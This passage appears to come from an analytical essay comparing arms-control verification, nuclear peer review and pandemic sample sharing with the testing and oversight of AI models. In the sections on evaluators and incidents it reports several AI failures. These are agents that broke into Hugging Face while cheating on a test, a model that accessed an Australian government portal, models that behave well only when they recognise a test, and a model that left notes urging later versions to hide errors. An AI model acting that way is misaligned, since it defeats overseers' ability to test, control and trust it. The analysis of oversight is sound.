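A rough calculation shows how weak. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m*. Richards and Zavales give a formula for the American test site in Nevada and another for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

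Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For magnitude 2.75, the first formula gives about 36 tonnes and the second about 5 tonnes. Neither formula was made for Lop Nur or for such small explosions. If China had set off 200 tonnes, decoupling would have had to weaken the signal by a factor of between 6 and 40. This is physically possible, since decoupling weakened the signal from a 1966 American nuclear explosion in a salt cavity by a factor of about 70. But an ordinary chemical explosion or a small earthquake could also produce a magnitude of 2.75.

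Other public evidence has not settled the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against a test. The United States may have secret intelligence that supports its claim, but it also had a motive to accuse China. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries, and that DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before he accused China.

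The shared data at least let other governments see how few conclusions the seismic evidence could support. To learn more, inspectors would have to visit the site. The treaty allows such visits if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once it is in force. Nine more countries must ratify it before then, including the United States and China.

### Why openness can be dangerous

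Monitoring data are easy to share when they reveal only what the agreement covers, but data about weapons usually reveal more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements. They say fear of cheating is not enough to explain it, because a state could in principle let inspectors go anywhere at any time. But inspectors who can prove that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

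In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A watches. If B cheats, it pays a cost *k* and has a chance *λ* of getting the weapon in a given period. If it does not succeed in that period, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. The most A can offer B for keeping the promise is worth *S*, and B loses this if A finds out. *G* is what B would gain from having the weapon, compared with being punished. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, B keeps its promise if

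[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1. If B has a 10% chance of success in each period, the right-hand side is 2, and A needs a detection rate of at least 11%. If B can arm faster and has a 20% chance, the right-hand side is 5 and the required rate rises to about 38%. Technologies that a state can develop quickly therefore need closer monitoring.

There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring B will accept. Suppose that any monitoring good enough to detect more than 30% of attempts would reveal so much about B's defences that A would do better to attack. B would refuse it. A deal is then possible in the first case, because 11% is below 30%. In the second case, 38% is above the limit, so the states cannot make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

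Some agreements avoid the problem because each side can monitor the other without its cooperation. Coe and Vaynman's example is the naval treaties between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. The naval powers accepted that spies would miss small violations, which let Japan build the oversized cruiser *Atago*.

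The theory could also explain Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s. Iraq often blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the security office that had hidden weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The CIA reportedly used inspections to contact people plotting against him, so he had reason to keep inspectors out even after he had no banned weapons left. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have avoided the 2003 war. That seems too confident, since the United States invaded after the IAEA had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

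Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries, and their documents show that officials in several countries worried about exposing secrets. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome, because a government that does not want an agreement can always cite spying as a reason to refuse. The danger of openness also depends on what leaders believe, which can change quickly. Soviet leaders opposed most inspections until the mid-1980s, when they decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. In her later book, Vaynman gives more weight to politics and argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

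### Seismic records and missile sites

A seismic recording shows when and roughly where an explosion took place and how large it was, but almost nothing about the bomb's design or where a country keeps its other weapons. Stations in neighbouring countries also record the explosion, so a government gains little by closing its own. States can therefore detect large secret tests with far less openness than would endanger anyone. Investigating very small explosions properly requires more openness, because it can only be done by visiting the test site, where visitors might see other secret work.

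Revealing where missiles are is dangerous because an enemy could target them. Concrete silos can't move and satellites can see them, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile launchers without inspections. Mobile missiles survive by staying hidden, so if Russia shared the live position of every mobile launcher, the United States could count them perfectly but could also use the data to destroy them.

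The negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty faced this problem because the treaty banned a class of missiles that were mostly mobile. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty gave American inspectors a permanent post at only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the exit could detect whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

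Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another check used under the same treaty. Inspectors could not tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 from the outside, so they measured the neutrons each gave off, which differed because the missiles carried different warheads. Any trained expert could check that measurement, but Fujimoto and Benz say this is not yet true of tests for harmful behaviour in AI systems.

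A neutral body can also see sensitive information and pass on only its conclusions, as the IAEA does. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides must trust that body to keep their secrets and report any cheating it finds. That trust is not easy to win after the CIA used inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

### New START

The United States and Russia shared much more sensitive information under New START, which limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Other countries saw only summary figures.

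Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and the bases they belonged to. Every missile had its own identification number, and the owner had to report any move from one base to another. Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and their hosts opened its front section. Covers hid the shape of the warheads, but the inspectors could still count them. Neither side had to say where its submarines or mobile launchers were on patrol.

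Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty's data exchange and inspections on its side, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. President Vladimir Putin complained that Western governments wanted to inspect bases that, he said, they had helped Ukraine attack. In response, the United States soon stopped sharing its own data.

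Putin's complaint is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument, but it is hard to know how seriously to take it. For decades, American satellites had shown where Russia's bomber bases were, and Russia also wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

Both countries said they would stay within the limits. Each could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. With inspections, it could have checked a sample of missiles. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the day before DiNanno accused China. StratNews Global reported that it was the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons.

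### Why sharing also has to pay

Countries also need a reason to share. Seismic data are useful to almost everyone who receives them, because they help with earthquake research and tsunami warnings. A country that hosts a station gets the data from all the others. But a country that sends samples of dangerous viruses may get very little back.

For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the laboratories passed them on to vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesian officials expected that in a pandemic their country would be unable to obtain or afford the vaccine.

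Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including itself, because scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was becoming more contagious. They were right about the danger, but Indonesia had found a flaw in the arrangement, which left it with nothing to bargain with once it had handed over its samples.

The refusal led WHO members to adopt a framework in 2011 under which companies that use the flu network help to pay for it and promise to supply a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. The framework is not binding, but the contracts with the companies are. The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to Covid-19.

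In May 2025 WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the idea to other diseases. Participating companies would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation. But governments left the details of this exchange to an annex due by May 2026, and they missed that date. The annex was still unfinished after an eighth round of talks in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Governments now aim to finish it by May 2027, a commitment they repeated in November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

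The delay arises partly because countries disagree about who should commit first. Many developing countries want firm promises of vaccines before they hand over samples and genetic sequences. Countries with large drug industries worry that strict conditions would slow research or discourage companies from taking part. Both concerns are reasonable, and the developing countries' concern is stronger for genetic sequences than for samples, because anyone can copy a sequence within minutes of its publication.

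Countries that report an outbreak may also suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The Pandemic Agreement's annex would not prevent such restrictions, but its guaranteed supply of vaccines would give countries a stronger reason to report. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, so the vaccine guarantee is not yet binding.

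## Sharing safety test results between companies and governments

A safety test of an AI model can reveal much more than a seismic recording of a bomb test, which is easy to share partly because it reveals so little about the bomb. A report on how well a model helps someone grow a dangerous virus might contain some of that help, and might also show a competitor how the model works. Nuclear power companies have had a milder version of this problem since 1979 and dealt with it by inspecting one another in private.

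### When a test becomes verification

If testers ask a model 200 questions about growing viruses and it answers 150 correctly, they have evaluated the model, but the result alone doesn't show whether its developer has kept a promise. The test becomes verification only if a rule requires the developer to show a particular result, for example that the model answers fewer than 100 of the questions when its safeguards are on.

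The rule must also specify details that an ordinary test leaves to the tester, such as how hard to try to get around the safeguards and what counts as a correct answer. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier must also establish which model, data and code a developer actually used. Otherwise, a company could submit a harmless version for testing and sell a different one. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments chose their own thresholds, so tests of their models are still mostly evaluations.

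Test results can travel in four directions, and the sender has something to fear in each.

| Direction | Example | What the sender fears |
|---|---|---|
| Company to government | Access to an unreleased model | Leaks, and evidence that a regulator or court could use |
| Government to government | Two institutes compare their tests of one model | Exposing secret knowledge of weapons, or harming its own companies |
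| Company to company | A warning about a way around safeguards | Helping a competitor, or breaking competition law |
| Any of them to the public | A published report | Teaching attackers, and bad publicity |

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, largely because another accident at any one plant could have ruined every utility. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in detail.

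An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks at the site and several more preparing for the visit and writing the report. Teams inspect each site every two years. The inspectors avoid checklists and watch how people work, including how operators handle a simulated emergency.

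Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a private meeting each year, INPO's president tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it there. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but when the commission reported in 2011, no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO passes useful lessons on to other plants without naming the site they came from.

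INPO officials defended this secrecy to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, saying that employees would speak less openly if the reports were public (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). They also expected that a utility facing public criticism would do only what the law requires, which is less than INPO asks for. This is plausible, since a list of every way a good plant falls short of excellence would alarm most readers.

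Utilities also have a financial reason to respond to peer pressure. A mutual insurer they own sees INPO's grades and charges the sites with the best grades less. It requires plants to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, so a utility that left could lose its coverage.

The government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept inspecting plants itself. Under a 1990 policy, its inspectors at each plant had to read reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) but could not take them away or base regulatory action on them. INPO also tells the NRC about serious problems. From late 1984, for example, INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO pressed the owner to improve, but only the NRC could order the plant to shut down, which it did. An INPO panel then condemned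 the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

This arrangement had drawbacks for the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a warning about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC published about 180 such warnings in the same period. It had also cut one kind of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had sent out.

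American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Utility officials give INPO much of the credit, though running time measures reliability as well as safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. INPO probably made American plants safer, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and nobody can separate their contributions.

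### The world association after Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its review teams consist mainly of engineers from plants in other countries. They give their report to the plant's operator, and WANO neither publishes it nor sends it to the national regulator. This let operators in the former Soviet bloc and the West discuss each other's weaknesses without involving their governments.

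WANO's reviews have less outside backing than INPO's, because no single insurer sets premiums for the world's reactors and national regulators vary widely in strength and independence. The reviews also focused on how people ran a plant and largely took its design for granted, so they were poorly suited to noticing that the sea wall at Fukushima in Japan was too low. After the 2011 accident there, WANO's members agreed that reviews would cover emergency planning and some design questions, and would take place every four years instead of every six.

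The IAEA also sends safety review teams to plants when governments invite them. It releases the teams' reports after 90 days unless the government objects, so peer review can still work when some findings are made public, at least when the host government has volunteered.

AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO. When American utilities founded it, they mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they did not lose customers by reporting problems frankly. But the leading AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. The National Commission noticed this difficulty among oil companies, which worried about exposing their technology and breaking competition law. AI developers also need no operating licence, and some insurers have tried to exclude AI claims.

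### Government tests before release

The voluntary understanding reached at Bletchley Park in November 2023 covered testing of the most capable models before and after release, but it gave governments no power to delay a release.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on AI safety tests. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American AI safety institute access to major new models before release. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to see how much each could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development.

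The testers evaluated the models before release but published their findings 28 days after Anthropic's release and 13 days after OpenAI's. The American testers had got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks, but customers could use the model for four weeks before they could read this.

In 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but both kept testing. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is better evidence of an effect than most voluntary arrangements can offer, because the testers found specific flaws that the company had missed.

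Britain also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025. In these non-binding agreements, Britain and the companies agreed to cooperate on AI security, but also on investment and the use of the companies' products in public services. A government that hopes to attract a company's investment may hesitate to publish a test result that embarrasses the company, although there is no public evidence that Britain has suppressed one.

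Companies have exchanged some results directly. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published what they found. The models were already on the market, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product.

### Joint tests by the institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco with institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried testing one model together, Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already made it available for anyone to download, so the institutes had no company secrets to protect.

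The first test used school mathematics problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and records and found that the differences came from how each institute's software picked the answer out of the model's text, and from limits on the length of the model's output. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

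A reading test produced a gap that the institutes could not fix by correcting code.

| Institute | Score on the reading test | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| Singapore | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United States | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, and the model reasons step by step |

The American testers had spent more time finding instructions that brought out Llama's best performance. An international rule banning models that scored above 80 would have banned Llama under the American test but allowed it under the other two, even though none of the institutes made a mistake. Such a rule would need to specify the testing method as well as the score.

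The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the largest so far. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the published list of participants for either exercise.

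One part of the agent exercise used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. One model behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, the highest rates of safe behavior were about 99%. The tasks and models were different, so this is only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

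The institutes also used two other AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. The models' grades differed from those of human graders in 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. In the part of the exercise that tested cyberattack skills, faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so their scores may have been too low.

The institutes published all these figures but identified the models only as Models A to F. INPO similarly withholds the names of plants when it shares lessons. Other testers can learn a good deal from the agent exercise, but a hospital or ministry choosing between AI products cannot tell which of them failed.

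In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping "safety" from the name changed less than it suggests, because the joint exercises had dealt mainly with testing methods from the start.

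The members have since agreed on some principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that testers should state their aims in advance and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. The members had not agreed on what to keep secret. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guide to good practice. Canada's institute separately argued that testers should be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold test questions about weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards. An attacker could use that material, and a future model might learn the answers if they appeared in its training data (UK AISI's account is in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

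All this would help governments to compare results, but the guide does not oblige any of them to share one.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

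Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, had argued for this kind of access. Outside testers had often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's own monitoring. Apollo would benefit from more embedded evaluation work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

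Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

Critics have accused INPO of a similar conflict of interest, because the utilities pay for it. But all the utilities contribute, according to how many reactors they own, so no single utility can dismiss an inspector it dislikes as easily as an AI company can dismiss an evaluator it hired.

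In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything itself, because some details would help malicious users and some, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material and publish evidence and conclusions. IAEA inspectors do much the same for governments, but under a treaty.

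OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do.

| Group | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Examine models during training |
| METR | Assess the behaviour of models, and the monitoring of them, in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training |
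| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended |

Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, with staff working on site, and Transluce has said in advance what it expects to publish (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows more than ordinary testing but less than Altman promised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine training data and query unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo may publish its own conclusions,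 though OpenAI can limit how much of the evidence Apollo includes. Apollo may also tell the public about these limits, which helps readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

Critics focused on Apollo's access to people, since it can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

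The restriction matters because Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to be among the few ways of verifying AI rules that need no new technology. These methods depend on employees feeling free to talk. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, two of whom believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious.

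Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. The arrangement still goes further than testing a finished model, and no law required it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state a specific safety claim and that the evaluator try to confirm or disprove it. A company might claim, for instance, that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. This brings evaluation closer to verification, because the company has to show something definite. But the company still writes the claim and may choose one that is easy to prove.

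### Reporting incidents: the Australian case

Even a good testing programme will miss some failures, so other people need to hear about them quickly. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The Australian government heard from OpenAI between 72 and 101 days after the event. OpenAI took at least a month to find out, and then between 10 and 40 days to report it. Until then, officials could not check what the model had seen or changed unless they had noticed the access themselves.

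Nuclear plants have much shorter reporting deadlines. An American operator has to notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within hours of many lesser events. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments responded by negotiating a convention that requires a state to notify others of any nuclear accident that could affect them across a border.

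AI has no equivalent convention. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and certain kinds of deception by a model, so access to a government portal might not qualify. Even if it did, the company would report to California, and the 15 days would not start until the company noticed the access weeks later. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would not have helped Australia either.

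Companies that expect lawsuits may also write fewer frank accounts of their mistakes. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

The Government Accountability Office noted that nuclear utilities had to report the facts of an event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made them public, while the analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations stayed private. AI companies could similarly notify those affected by an incident promptly and have experts discuss its causes confidentially. For most incidents, companies now decide for themselves when to disclose either the facts or the analysis.

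### Whether outside testers can keep up

Some critics doubt that outsiders can test the most advanced models. Rost argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this becomes less true as AI systems improve. The joint test of Llama gives this objection some support. With the same model, the American institute scored nearly ten points higher than the British one because it prepared better instructions, so a less skilled tester might report that a dangerous model is harmless.

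Public institutes rarely match what AI companies pay, and non-profit evaluators need a source of funding. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dealt with a similar gap by paying industry salaries and borrowing staff from the utilities. Borrowing staff would be harder in AI, because companies would be much less willing to let a competitor's engineers look at an unreleased model.

Testers can find faults in a model without being able to build one. The American institute found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without having developed it. Government testers may also have classified knowledge about weapons that no company has. Outsiders can prove that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can prove it is safe, because proving safety requires them to think of nearly everything the model might do.

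A harder problem is that models can sometimes recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2%, just as a plutonium accountant cannot correct for a biased scale by weighing repeatedly.

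Rost says that even full access to a model's internal files and training records does not solve this. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for reading a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. For now, a clean test result is weak evidence that a model will behave well once people use it, and a model that behaves well only when tested could easily satisfy a treaty that relied on such results alone.

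Embedded evaluators may do somewhat better because they can also look at ordinary work. One of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether models try to undermine their developers' control during internal use, when there is no test for them to recognise. Training records can also help. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have seen those notes.

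## Who takes part in the AI summits and the UN's AI forums

Fewer than 30 countries took part in the first AI summit in 2023, and more than 90 signed the declaration of the fourth in February 2026. Five months later, the UN held the first meeting of an AI forum open to all 193 of its members. The network of AI testing institutes began with ten members. A small invited group can usually agree on more than a universal forum, which must satisfy governments that want different things from AI, but a universal forum has a better claim to speak for everyone.

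### Why a larger group might promise less

Under consensus, a text can be no stricter than its least willing participant will accept. Suppose we rate possible rules from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (very strict), and each state has a limit at a random point on that scale. The lowest limit in a group of *n* states is then, on average:

100 ÷ (n + 1)

This gives about 9 for ten states, about 3.4 for the 28 countries at the first AI summit, and about 0.5 for the whole UN.

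The calculation assumes that every state must accept the same rule and that nobody can pay or persuade a reluctant one. Real agreements often relax both assumptions. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts and later set up a fund to help pay for them, so it could include poor countries without weakening the limits on rich ones. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off between breadth and depth can disappear when members may accept different obligations.

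The governments with the most to lose from rules on advanced AI are those whose companies build it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, according to UN figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. If one of those two is the state least willing to accept rules, excluding a hundred smaller countries from the talks would do very little to strengthen an agreement.

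A group can also start with strict rules and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a forum that starts with its most committed members can end up with deeper rules than one that starts with everybody. The Montreal Protocol grew in roughly this way, from about two dozen signatories in 1987 to every country. But latecomers had good reasons to join, because members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders and the fund helped poorer members. A strict AI forum would need a similar incentive, such as access to advanced chips. Its rules would also not cover most of the danger until the main developers joined.

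### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who did not | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No government present refused | Catastrophic risk from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China, at the ministers' meeting | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
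| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain and several others | Investment and public benefit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 countries | No major AI power | Access and development |

Britain invited China but not Russia to the Bletchley Park summit. About 150 people came, including the heads of several AI companies. All the governments there, including China's, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it obliged them to do little except keep talking. Only the EU and ten countries, mostly allies and not including China, took part in the session that produced the understanding on testing models.

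The Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, fits the argument less well. On the first day, leaders met by video and signed a general declaration. On the second, a larger group of ministers made a more specific promise to work on shared thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and to have proposals to discuss before the next summit. The companies also made their safety pledges at the summit.

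The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. India co-chaired the summit, and more than 1,000 people attended from over 100 countries. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, describes how France shifted the summit's focus away from safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Companies and researchers who wanted to present safety work hired rooms in hotels around the city.

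Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The British government said it did too little to address national security and gave too little practical clarity on global governance. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and attacked burdensome regulation. RUSI adds that the United States had reportedly wanted the statement to leave out existential risk, the environment and the UN. A stronger passage on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

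A year later, both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. It dealt with sovereignty, wider access to AI resources and support for local innovation, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. It created no way to track whether anyone kept the voluntary commitments. Leading companies also pledged to publish anonymised data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages. These pledges included nothing like the promise at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, a position it evidently thought was compatible with signing the declaration.

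One of the least demanding texts therefore has the most signatories, which fits the argument. But the host and the American government both changed between Seoul and Paris, and either change could have weakened the text even if the membership had stayed the same. Britain and the United States, which refused to sign in Paris, had both been at Bletchley, and RUSI notes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. There is no sign that the new participants blocked a stronger agreement on catastrophic risk, since the French hosts had not proposed one and the United States would not have accepted it.

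### A loss of purpose or a correction

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the summit series lost its purpose in Paris. In his view, Bletchley was unusual because its participants took seriously the possibility that companies would succeed in building AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The UN, the G20 and other bodies were already discussing the wider social effects of AI. Velasco and colleagues had similarly written a month before Paris that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. If the summits also turned to jobs, culture and investment, they would duplicate work done elsewhere and leave those systems without a dedicated forum.

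The opposing view is that a few rich states chose the subject at Bletchley and later hosts corrected that choice. Most countries have no company that could build a dangerous frontier model. Many of them worry more about unreliable electricity, or about AI that works badly in their languages. The Indian Express reports that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. A government outside the United States and China may reasonably ask why it should spend a summit discussing how to restrain a technology it cannot yet obtain.

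Hickok and colleagues credit India, the first developing country to host, with putting such concerns at the centre of its summit, but they are much less impressed by who had influence there. Civil society groups could hold sessions in New Delhi, but the organisers kept them out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke. They write that the lasting image was of Modi holding hands with the heads of mostly American technology companies. If developing countries gain access to AI on these companies' terms, they may end up renting it.

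The correction was justified for New Delhi, but it does not describe Paris well. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that the French summit also said little about the harms AI was already causing, so it did not simply exchange distant risks for present ones. Developing countries also need protection from a catastrophe at least as much as rich ones do. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model would reach countries that had no say in how the model was tested, many of which have weak health systems. Developing countries' interest in access is a good reason to add it to the agenda, but it does not explain why the original subject nearly vanished.

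### The UN's Global Dialogue

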